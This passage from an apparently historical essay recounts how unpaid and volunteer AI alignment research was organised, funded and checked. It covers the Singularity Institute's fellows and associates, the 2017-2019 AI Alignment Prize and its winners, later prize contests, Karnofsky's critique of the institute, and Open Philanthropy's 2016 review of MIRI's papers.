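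These accounts appear under the December call, where they served to encourage applicants. People who had a bad summer would have been less likely to come back to the house or to comment, so the praise doesn't show what a typical visitor thought.

Salamon now invited people on a rolling basis. She worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out, and wrote that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". Nineteen people had emailed when she reported a count. She was slow to answer many of them, and one person who wrote on 10 January still had no reply when he asked about it on the forum.

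A month without pay was an obstacle for some. One reader said he would find it difficult to manage, though he didn't blame the institute. Another asked why the institute was recruiting from a largely amateur forum when it could approach people at companies like Google, Intel and IBM. The institute couldn't have offered those people much more than a room.

### What the fellows produced

Salamon advertised five kinds of project in December 2009: research on decision theory and related foundations of AI, a forecasting website called The Uncertain Future, better material for LessWrong, popular writing and videos about AI risk, and academic papers.

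The website was finished first. Users enter their own probabilities for events such as advances in computing, and the site calculates what those probabilities imply about the future of technology. Work on it had begun in 2008, before the fellows arrived, and a public test version appeared on 12 December 2009, less than two weeks after Salamon's call. The institute released the site's source code in February 2011.

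The papers took much longer. In 2010 the institute asked donors to support a list of named papers and hoped fellows and other helpers would write many of them. A paper on whether human goals are coherent appeared at a conference on general AI that year, and one on software minds and economic growth appeared at a conference on computing and philosophy. A conference accepted a paper on containing a superintelligence, but the organisers then cancelled the event. An outside author never delivered a paper on charitable giving to reduce AI risk, and the person who took it over had still not finished it in 2011. The institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to complete the papers.

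In February 2011, Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, and his colleagues described it differently to Karnofsky. According to Karnofsky's notes, they said it was mostly a way to bring interesting people to the institute for a few months. The fellows at the time were working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Murray later added that they had also been trying to formalise and revise updateless decision theory, and studying ways to increase human intelligence. Salamon's list had included decision theory but not the Fermi paradox or intelligence enhancement.

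The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff told Karnofsky that it had "almost paid for itself" in donations. They also said that the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. If the programme ran all year at that price, it cost $180,000. Donations that nearly covered this would have been roughly 40 to 70 per cent of what the institute raised from everyone but Thiel. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the programme had usually cost less, or that the staff were generous in crediting donations to it.

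The notes are also inconsistent about who received the $1,500 a month. According to one sentence, all the fellows did, but according to the next, only Murray and two others did. The second version fits Salamon's call.

Murray told Karnofsky that the programme would end in its current form at the end of March and that a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow in June. Murray left at the end of the summer to start a business. The institute still accepted visiting fellows in July 2012, but by then it described them as people who came for short periods to work on research projects.

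The programme was better at finding staff than at producing papers. Muehlhauser, the best example, recounts in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had assumed he wasn't special enough to be even an unpaid fellow until Louie Helm, who coordinated the volunteers, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. As an unpaid fellow, he spent more than 100 hours working with the staff on the institute's first strategic plan. Within nine months of first contacting the institute, he was running it. Helm had also been a volunteer, and became director of development.

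Amy Willey began an internship at the institute in September 2009 and uncovered an embezzlement that November. The institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December. According to Timelines, it reported $118,803 in thefts for that year, enough to fund the fellows programme for nearly eight months at its 2011 price.

### Research associates

The institute launched the research associates programme in 2011. A forum member asked whether the institute's support was enough to let associates do research full time, and was told that it was not and that the institute needed more money for that. The institute liked the programme because it could support additional research at almost no cost.

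In its *Strategic Plan* (August 2011), the Singularity Institute said that even if donations stayed level, it would invite four to eight more associates working on AI, decision theory and related subjects, make its volunteer website public, and train more organisers. It also hoped that LessWrong members would solve research problems together, as they had already done in decision theory. If annual donations rose by $500,000, it planned to hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer school for winners of mathematics and computing contests, and offer large prizes.

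The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, reported in a July newsletter that it had recruited several more associates and about a dozen remote researchers (MIRI, 2012). The remote researchers found and summarised scientific literature, mostly in psychology, computer science and forecasting. Their pay started at $14 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, and the institute didn't care about their age or credentials. A LessWrong member suggested labelling the researchers' posts there as sponsored, partly out of courtesy to people who wrote careful posts unpaid.

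By 2012 the institute was paying people to summarise other people's research while its associates did original research unpaid. This made some sense, because few people would do a literature search for pleasure, and the institute could specify the work in advance and check the result. Muehlhauser had already learned that volunteers rarely finished such jobs.

The associates included Daniel Dewey, who also designed the institute's template for papers, and Hibbard, who had attacked its theories on SL4 nine years earlier. In 2012 the institute offered a $1,000 prize, named after Alan Turing, for the best paper on AI safety at a conference on general AI. A jury from the institute gave the prize to Hibbard for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", as Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced. Because Hibbard was one of the institute's own associates, the award is weak evidence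 of the paper's quality, but it does show that the institute held no grudge over his earlier criticism.

### Counting the papers

The institute kept a count of peer-reviewed publications by its salaried research fellows and its associates. The count left out conference papers without peer review, reports on the institute's own website and everything on LessWrong.

| Years | Salaried research fellows | Research associates | Total |
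|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2012 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Yudkowsky wrote all four staff papers from the first twelve years, and Dewey wrote the associates' paper, "Learning What to Value", in 2011. The associates wrote four papers in 2012. Hibbard wrote two, Dewey wrote one, and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wrote one on safety engineering for general AI.

Only one of the eight papers from 2012 had an author who was on the institute's staff for the whole year. Of the four counted as staff work, Kaj Sotala wrote or co-wrote three, and the institute hired him only late that year. The fourth was by Shulman, who was on staff all year, and Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford.

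The count also depends on journals' and publishers' schedules. Earlier in 2012 the institute had expected a different set of eight papers, six of them by staff or by Sotala. Four of these slipped into 2013, including three that Muehlhauser, Salamon, Helm and Yudkowsky had written in various combinations, some with outside co-authors. Four others took their place, three of them by associates. The rise from five papers in twelve years to eight in one is still too large to be just an accident of timing.

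Several of the papers appeared at small conferences on general AI, where the audience already took the subject seriously. Peer review there was a real check, but passing it didn't mean the wider field had accepted the work.

### Why the associates published more

Of the three schemes, only the associates programme regularly produced published research, probably because of whom it chose. Hibbard, for example, had been writing about safe AI since 2001 and had a university post in another subject. Associates could work from home and spend a year on a paper if necessary, while visiting fellows had at most three months and were often learning the subject from the beginning. Among the volunteers, Shulman wrote several papers before the institute hired him in 2011, but he had been working with it for years.

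It is hard to know how much credit the institute deserves for the associates' papers. A grant for a plane ticket may have persuaded someone to submit a paper, and belonging to a group may have kept people interested. But Hibbard had written on the subject for a decade without the institute's help, and he might well have written his 2012 papers anyway. The programme was good value partly because universities and other employers were paying the associates' living costs.

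Visitors also had few clear problems to work on. In late 2011, Kruel asked Muehlhauser what he would tell someone as capable as the mathematician Terence Tao who offered to work full time on Friendly AI without pay. Muehlhauser listed several questions, such as how an agent that can edit its own source code could still make good decisions, and how it could keep the same goals while its understanding of the world changed. But he said that the institute hadn't yet explained these problems in full technical detail because it was short of researchers and money. It presumably had no technical brief for summer students either. Clarifying the open problems was the first research task in the strategic plan, and the institute reported in July 2012 that it had outlined them.

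Writing was another bottleneck. Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had 30 to 40 papers for which "the conceptual work has been done" and which only needed someone to write them. That may have been optimistic, since people often discover that a proof or an argument doesn't work by writing it out in full. The job was also unattractive to volunteers, who would have to spend months explaining somebody else's idea.

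Muehlhauser didn't think publications were the best measure of progress. He had arrived wanting the institute to publish in mainstream journals, but changed his mind within weeks of moving to California. He argued that more people read good blog posts than journals, and that a paper could take between four months and two years to appear. He preferred the example of the Polymath Project, in which Gowers posted an unsolved mathematical problem on his blog in 2009 and 27 people wrote 800 comments on it. After 37 days Gowers was confident they had solved it. Muehlhauser said LessWrong had already done something similar, though not quite as fast, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory.

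The comparison is fair in some ways. Updateless decision theory and Slepnev's cooperating programs were at least as original as anything on the institute's list of papers, and both came from people outside its schemes. But Gowers had begun with a precise mathematical problem, so participants could tell whether they had solved it, while much of the work on LessWrong was working out what the problem was. Two of the participants in Gowers's project had also won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

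Muehlhauser didn't want to rely on unpaid work for long. When Kruel asked what the institute would do with $10 million or $100 million, Muehlhauser said he would try to persuade the world's best mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and AI researchers to come, and pay those who agreed. He thought collaboration over the internet was nice to have, but that many things would go faster if these people were in one building with nothing else to do.

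## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

The Singularity Institute's 2012 prize was worth only $1,000. In November 2017, three people started a bigger contest without the backing of an organisation. Vladimir Slepnev, whose theorem about cooperating programs had begun as a forum post, ran it with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and co-author of the 2014 paper on Slepnev's theorem, funded it.

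### The rules

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 on LessWrong for work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment. Entries had to contain new ideas and be first published online between 3 November and 31 December. They could be any length, and blog posts were as acceptable as papers. Technical, philosophical and strategic work qualified, but general AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems did not. People entered by posting a link under the announcement or sending an email.

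Someone who worked on alignment for a living asked whether it would be better to leave the contest to newcomers. The organisers replied that they certainly didn't want to exclude experts. Another reader wondered what chance an amateur would have if professionals entered.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev judged the entries subjectively, and Christiano had the final say. They planned to choose one to five winners and give at least half the money to the best entry. They named only the winners. When a reader asked for links to every first-round entry, an organiser refused because much of the prize's value came from drawing attention to the best work.

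One reader pointed out that the rules rewarded waiting until the deadline, since late entrants could learn from early ones. Entering early had one advantage, as the organisers might send comments in time for the entrant to improve the entry.

Slepnev wrote many of these comments and summed them up in early 2018 in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*. Some of the correspondence had taught him a lot, but he had mostly repeated the same advice. He compared alignment to building a bridge across a river. The builder has to start from the near bank, which has materials people understand, such as mathematics and computer science. The far bank has things like desire, empathy and respect, which would be very useful for the bridge, but nobody knows how they work inside. One first-round entry, "Raising Moral AI", proposed letting robots learn from pain, which is also on the far bank.

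Slepnev also warned against training a neural network to imitate human values, because the imitation could pass many tests for the wrong reasons. An entrant objected that software architects always begin with a vague plan and break it into parts that are a little less vague. He argued that an unspecified part isn't a serious flaw at that stage, but a part as hard to build as the whole would be. Slepnev answered that alignment was more like fundamental science, and that many pages of the entrant's software design hadn't advanced his understanding at all. He suggested telling contestants to advance the frontier "by one inch" instead of trying to solve the whole problem.

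The entrant was right that a rough plan for a complete AI helps people choose what to work on. But a judge with 40 entries to read can check a small result much more easily than such a plan.

### Four rounds and $60,000

In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported receiving far more good entries than they had hoped for, and they tripled the prize money. They started a second round the same day.

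| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Minimum promised | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November–31 December 2017 | just over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| 2 | 15 January–1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 15 April–30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 15 July–31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

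The total was $60,000. LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives it as $50,000, but this must be an addition error, because the page's figures for each round match those in the organisers' announcements.

The fall in entries after the second round may look a little steeper than it was, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants in the third round, some of whom may have submitted several entries. They thought two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open for more than five. They also limited each person to one entry and promised to try to comment on every early one, but received only ten entries.

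These were the winners:

| Round | Winner | Prize | Subject of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scott Garrabrant | $5,000 | The different ways that optimising a stand-in for a goal can fail |
| 1 | Tobias Baumann | $2,000 | Giving an AI an extra, harmless goal, so that blackmailers threaten that one instead |
| 1 | Vanessa Kosoy | $2,000 | Proofs of how well an agent performs if it can hand decisions to an adviser |
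| 1 | John Maxwell | $2,000 | A design for a friendly AI that generates its own system of concepts |
| 1 | Alex Mennen | $2,000 | How agents can make themselves understandable to each other, and how to learn a simple agent's goals |
| 1 | Caspar Oesterheld | $2,000 | Which decision theories an AI would learn from being trained with rewards |
| 2 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | $5,000 | The possible sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning |
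| 2 | Scott Garrabrant | $4,000 | Four posts, one of them on whether a safe design stays safe as the AI becomes more capable |
| 2 | Stuart Armstrong | $3,000 | How to work out people's values when those values are incomplete or contradictory |
| 2 | Vanessa Kosoy | $2,000 | The mathematics of agents that choose at random among good options instead of always taking the best |
| 2 | Alex Zhu | $1,000 | New ways of framing several alignment problems |
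| 3 | Vanessa Kosoy | $7,500 | A research agenda based on the mathematical theory of learning |
| 3 | Alexander Turner | $2,500 | Limiting an AI's side effects to an approved list |
| 4 | Alexander Turner | $7,500 | Penalising an AI for changing what it would be able to achieve |
| 4 | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | $7,500 | The problems facing an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about |
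| 4 | Ryan Carey | $2,500 | Repairs to a method for making an AI accept correction |
| 4 | Wei Dai | $2,500 | How AI systems might corrupt people's values, by accident or on purpose |

The judges rewarded Maxwell's entry, saying they weren't fans of the overall proposal but found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing.

Garrabrant's first winning post was about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. He separated four ways this can happen, which are easy to see when a school selects pupils by exam score:

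- The top scorer probably had some luck as well as knowledge.
- A pattern that holds among ordinary scores may break down among extreme ones.
- Teaching exam technique raises scores without adding to the knowledge they are supposed to measure.
- Pupils who know how the school selects may cheat.

An AI that maximises a stand-in for what people want could fail in any of these ways. Hibbard's smile recogniser, which Yudkowsky had attacked on SL4, was such a stand-in. Another entrant worked with Garrabrant to develop the post into a formal paper and submitted it in the second round.

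Turner wanted to prevent side effects. If someone tells a robot to cross a room quickly, it may break a vase on the way because nobody told it not to. Turner's first approach, whitelisting, has the designer list the kinds of change the robot may cause and penalizes the robot for any other. But such a robot may try to stop people from changing things, a fault called clinginess. Demski considered this the method's most damning failure, and his comment led Turner to write a second post on overcoming it.

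Turner's entry for the fourth round replaced the list with a comparison. The robot estimates how well it could pursue a range of other goals after an action and how well it could if it did nothing. The penalty grows with the difference. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty because the robot can no longer achieve any goal that requires an intact vase.

The 17 awards went to only 14 people. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won $30,500 between them, about half the total, not counting the $7,500 that Garrabrant shared with Demski. The organisers described three winners, Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, as unaffiliated, and these three received $5,000 in total.

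### Did the prize bring in new work?

Although Garrabrant worked for MIRI, he said he probably wouldn't have finished his first-round post without the prize. It had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written. He said finishing it also got him writing in public and led to the posts he had published since.

In a comment on the same announcement, an amateur wrote that the prize had spurred him to put some effort into alignment. He was sure the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that he was motivated by seeing that serious researchers wanted to hear from people like him. Another reader might have entered if he had realised that blog posts were eligible.

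First prize in the second round went to Everitt and Hutter for a 67-page paper, which caused an argument. Hutter was at the Australian National University, and Everitt was both there and at the AI company DeepMind. One reader saw no point in rewarding a paper that was already in the works if the prize was meant to stimulate research that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. Paying only for additional work would save him some money, but every winner would then have to make it look as though the prize had caused the entry, which nobody could easily check. He already wished that researchers felt less of this pressure. These are good reasons for paying professionals, but they don't show that the prize produced anything new. Everitt wrote that he valued the recognition more than the money,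 as Maxwell had said in the previous round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) kept the rules largely the same for the third round.

When the organisers closed the contest on 20 January 2019, forum members discussed its effects. Someone who worked on LessWrong said that, as far as he could see, no winner had a full-time job or project outside alignment, and that they either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to concentrate on it for the prize. He hadn't entered because he had a job and thought a winning entry would take about a month.

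Turner replied that he was a counterexample. When he wrote his third-round entry, he was researching the computational design of molecules and finishing his coursework. He worked on whitelisting for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, and thought about it on walks, in the shower and in boring classes. He solved the clinginess problem on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland after about five hours, then spent three more on the formal version and five on the presentation.

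A student could therefore win in his spare time. But the prize did not prompt Turner's work on whitelisting, which he had developed for an internship application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and extended as his final project for a statistics course. He also said he would probably have given up after the second round if the prize had been his only motive. When he won again, CHAI (2019) announced him as a former intern.

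Kosoy's case is better evidence that the prize made a difference. She said she would probably not have written the essay on her research agenda without it, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but thought an essay would suit the contest. In hindsight she thought the essay was worth the time even without the prize. The agenda has also lasted. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* later introduced her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and a charitable fund, and set out to explain the agenda to beginners.

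The prize seems to have got both Garrabrant and Kosoy to write up ideas they already had. That was useful, since Muehlhauser had complained in 2011 that dozens of the Singularity Institute's papers were waiting for somebody to write them. But the organisers wanted much more than this, and the only evidence is what a few people, mostly winners, said about their own motives. One participant said he had considered doing extra work for the prize money but hadn't done any.

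Turner thought the prize had also discouraged some people. He estimated that about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on alignment tried at the beginning and then gave up, because the winning entries were more polished than anything they could produce. He had felt this himself in the second round. His figure is the number of entries in the first round minus the number in the last, so it doesn't show why anyone left. But at least two others in the discussion shared his impression, and one of them had lost interest because the money seemed to go to established people for work they would have done anyway.

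Another member thought this judgement was premature. He argued that if a few people produce most of the valuable research, they will win a new prize at first, and it may take more than a year before promising outsiders trust that the money will continue and put in the effort to catch up. He thought funders should commit to several rounds in advance. The organisers had announced only one round at a time, so nobody could plan six months of work around the prize.

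### Why it ended

Slepnev suggested stopping, and the others agreed. He believed that nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000, so the contest depended on its prestige, which would fall further as entries declined. The first rounds had attracted people because they were new. He had no good ideas for making the contest grow, and he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing. Ten times the money might have brought in more people, but he expected most of their entries to be bad.

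A critic answered that the number of entries should level off, because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. The figures don't clearly support either view. Entries fell only from 12 to 10 between the last two rounds, but the fourth round was open for more than twice as long as the third. Over the four rounds, the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by about three quarters. This suggests that money wasn't the main attraction, although entrants couldn't know in advance how many rivals they would have or how much the judges would add to the pool.

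The same critic asked why the organisers didn't carry on until a round produced nothing worth a prize, since they would lose very little by stopping then. Someone replied that the prize was still a good way to spend money, and that it mainly required time.

Other members suggested changes. One wanted to split the contest into a conventional award to raise the field's prestige and a fund for people who couldn't get money elsewhere. The fund would pay as soon as a piece of work was good enough, minus any salary or grant the author had already received for it. This would have addressed the complaint about funded winners, but someone would have had to check each author's income.

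Slepnev changed his mind during the discussion and concluded that it would be better to spend the money on bringing more people into the field. He thought a competition was probably the wrong way to do this because beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes". He suggested a fairly flat subsidy for studying and mentoring instead. Others warned that mentors were the scarcest resource, since most people who could mentor were already doing so, and that money was unlikely to produce more of them.

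Mowshowitz promised that within a month he would write up what he had learned from the prize. Several readers reminded him, and one later looked through his posts and couldn't find the write-up.

### Larger contests

Later funders offered much more money. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. According to LessWrong, the center received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners. About one entry in six won, roughly the same proportion as in the AI Alignment Prize, but the average award was more than twice as large. Entrants also worked on a single problem, whereas the earlier prize had asked for any advance in AI alignment.

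That autumn the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis changed its estimates by a set amount. For example, it estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI if someone built such an AI by 2070, and would pay for an argument that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%. The fund soon collapsed. Open Philanthropy (2023) started the smaller AI Worldviews Contest, partly to persuade people who had begun essays for the Future Fund to publish them. Its questions were how likely human-level AI was by 2043, and how likely a catastrophe would be if such AI arrived by 2070.

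In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions. Six won prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays. Even with prizes this large, the judging was still subjective, and Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners.

In autumn 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered whether somebody should offer tens of millions of dollars or more for solutions to alignment problems. Its researcher spent only about 16 hours on the question and had no experience of prizes, but several of the conclusions fit what happened in 2018. The size of a prize seemed only weakly linked to its prestige. Successful prizes had often set engineering problems with a clear criterion for winning, while alignment contestants might have to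 satisfy a few researchers' opinions. Large salaries might also work better than prizes, because people would work nearly full-time instead of for a few optional hours.

ALTER, a non-profit that supports alignment research, later held a prize contest and promised to consider interested winners for research posts. The organiser said that hiring researchers this way was the main reason for the contest.

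## How unpaid work was checked

The AI Alignment Prize had three named judges, but most unpaid work had none. An academic editor usually sends a paper to two or three specialists and publishes it only if they are satisfied. On the mailing lists and LessWrong, readers could look for mistakes only after a post appeared.

### Comments, votes and proofs

Readers did most of the checking in comments. Their comments could be very good, as when Wei Dai and others worked through Vladimir Slepnev's proof and asked about its weak steps. But nobody had to read a post, so one without objections might be sound or might have had no careful readers. In 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, he tried to make the process more orderly. Under one long post, he promised that the institute would answer every question if readers quoted the passage they disputed and put each question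 in a separate comment.

Votes were quicker, but people could vote without understanding the work, and some voters at first favoured mistaken objections to Slepnev's proof. Someone who knew the institute's visiting fellows programme recalled that it scored fellows mainly on the votes they received on LessWrong and their conference papers. Fellows therefore had a reason to write what forum members already liked.

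Rewriting a theory is a stricter test than voting on it, because the writer has to decide what every term means. McAllister's formula for updateless decision theory, for example, makes the theory's central gap easy to see. At workshops, several people worked on one problem for days, and at the 2013 workshop they also checked their results by computer. The strictest test is to have a computer check a proof line by line. The work on bounded programs was not tested this way until 2026, when the check exposed an error by professional researchers.

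These methods suit theorems because a competent reader can check a proof from the text alone, whether or not its author has a degree. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, and a strategic argument may never get a clear test. The Singularity Institute believed that somebody had to work out a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built a machine smarter than people, and that the Institute was well placed to do it. No proof could establish either belief. Even a correct theorem may not make any real machine safer.

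### Karnofsky's critique and Muehlhauser's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute's plan from a donor's point of view. In 2012, a year after interviewing its staff, he posted a long critique on LessWrong and advised people not to donate to the institute.

He had three objections to the institute's ideas. He thought an AI built to maximise some formula for human good would be extremely dangerous, even if its designers had worked hard on the formula. He thought the institute had ignored "tool AI", which would work out a plan and show it to people without acting on it. And he thought the institute's picture of the future depended on more separate assumptions than it seemed to. He admitted that he couldn't make a rigorous case against the institute, because its arguments were too vague to rebut.

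A reader reposted the part about the organisation as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, so that it could be discussed separately. Karnofsky argued that claims this important should have won more impressive endorsements if the institute had argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement from either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak he suspected they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Both might have supported the institute because of its annual conference.

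Karnofsky's other main complaint was about feedback. A business finds out fairly soon whether customers will pay, but a charity with a distant goal can go wrong for years without noticing. He thought the institute had passed up chances to test itself, such as by making something useful that outsiders would recognise as an achievement. This worried him more because its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play. He feared that when outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its members would blame the outsiders' poor reasoning rather than revise the arguments.

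The point about feedback is stronger than the point about endorsements. Well-known people can ignore a new subject for reasons unrelated to its merits, and most had never looked at this one. A commercial success wouldn't have shown that the institute was right about AI either, but because the institute couldn't test its main belief, it had more reason to test whatever else it could.

The comments suggest that forum members could repeat a criticism for years without anybody having to answer it. One reader said that most of these points had long been "bubbling beneath the surface" and that he assumed everyone already agreed with them. Another had often heard on LessWrong that giving to the institute was a good idea, and credited Karnofsky with changing his mind.

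In a long reply, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, which Ben Goertzel had complained about two years earlier. He also agreed that it lacked impressive endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He thought its people were more rational than most, but that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were, and that its leaders had often been pretty irrational about running an organisation. When he became director and called the institute's official advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

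Karnofsky had also raised the thefts of 2009, which came to more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser reported that the institute had won judgments against two former employees and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members and a treasurer who was not on staff now checked the accounts regularly.

He conceded much less about AI itself. Following Yudkowsky, he argued that a tool could also do great harm, and that either kind of machine would need experts who could foresee what a mathematical design would do. He added that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent, because agents are more useful. Companies have since built agents in large numbers. The complaint that the institute had never discussed tool AI irritated Yudkowsky, who listed prominent thinkers who each had a different "obvious" solution and said that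 none of them had thought tool AI was the obvious one.

On feedback, Muehlhauser said that commercial products would distract the institute from its work, and that nobody gets quick feedback on forecasts that look 30 years ahead. He also said it had done so little research because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need exceptional mathematicians, so it had tried to attract supporters first. This explanation is reasonable, but donors had still been paying for an organisation whose central work had hardly begun.

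By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI and had written an account of why he used to be dismissive. He was now executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and considered those risks an outstanding cause. Informal talks with the institute, by then called MIRI, had helped persuade the funder to look into the subject, but he still had strong doubts about MIRI's research.

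### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's technical work but found its quality hard to judge, because few people outside MIRI clearly had the right background. MIRI paid its researchers by then, but they worked in the style hobbyists had developed on LessWrong, so the review is the best outside test that style received.

MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered particularly noteworthy. At the funder's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff. Four of the funder's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers so that two of them read each one. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI asked to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a member of the funder's staff, saw it. Dewey spent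 about 100 hours on MIRI's research plans, and the whole group met for a day to compare impressions.

Before the reviews began, the funder asked MIRI's director, Nate Soares, to predict them. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) contains his rough forecasts and his answers to the reviewers.

| Subject of the paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers (bad / middling / good) | What reviewers thought |
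|---|---|---|
| Software that lets a proof system reason about its own proofs | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive |
| Giving probabilities to mathematical statements | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently correct, but not very significant |
| Learning to predict when answers may arrive very late | 35% / 57% / 8% | Gaps in the main proof, and little that was new |
| A Bayesian account of approximation (an unfinished draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

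The first paper did much better than Soares expected. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program. The two advisers were more doubtful that it mattered, because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb or learned reasoning rather than proving theorems.

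The second paper was about uncertainty caused by limited computing power. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory gives the statement "it is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, since the answer is fixed, but a sensible person would say about 1 in 10. The paper defines a standard for such estimates and gives a method that eventually meets it. One reviewer objected that the method is extraordinarily slow, and that someone who stops it early probably can't tell how good the estimate is. Soares answered that he wasn't looking for a practical method. The existing ideal theories of learning can't be computed at all, so he considered a method that a computer could run in principle to be progress.

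Any competent reader can check a proof, but the third paper shows why someone outside the project needs to do it. Before the review, Soares, one of the paper's three authors, told the funder he would be quite surprised if anyone found a serious technical flaw. A reviewer then noticed that a step in the main proof applied a rule that holds only for fixed numbers to a number that depended on chance. The reviewer thought the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

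Overall, Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the first paper. Its advisers compared the combined results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially more. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, which strengthens this criticism.

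The funder gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else did. Karnofsky and his colleagues doubted the mathematics that followed this early writing on Friendly AI.

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and conceded that it might have explained its results badly if reviewers couldn't see why they mattered. Its staff objected that the funder had left out a paper MIRI had written for academics, which Soares had given at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. A critic on the EA Forum thought MIRI had made the bigger mistake by not sending its most impressive papers, since doubts about the technical quality of its work were well known.

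Some of the reviewers also had ties to MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, which is one reason the funder preferred newer work, and Dewey had been one of the Singularity Institute's unsalaried associates. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's research. He had also thought about these questions the longest, so his optimism could reflect either a better understanding of the research or sympathy for MIRI.

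MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. Yudkowsky explained why before the reviews came in. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores. Readers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have found those ideas themselves. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject.

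He may be right about some ideas. FairBot takes one sentence to describe, and the proof that two copies cooperate takes five lines. But shallow ideas are simple too, so a reviewer needs some way to tell them from deep ones. If good and bad work would have received the same lukewarm reviews, the reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress, and a donor has to rely on MIRI's own account of it.

The confidential fifth result, called logical induction, was a more general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed the result very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's work. Most of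 its own advisers' arguments still left it sceptical.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts

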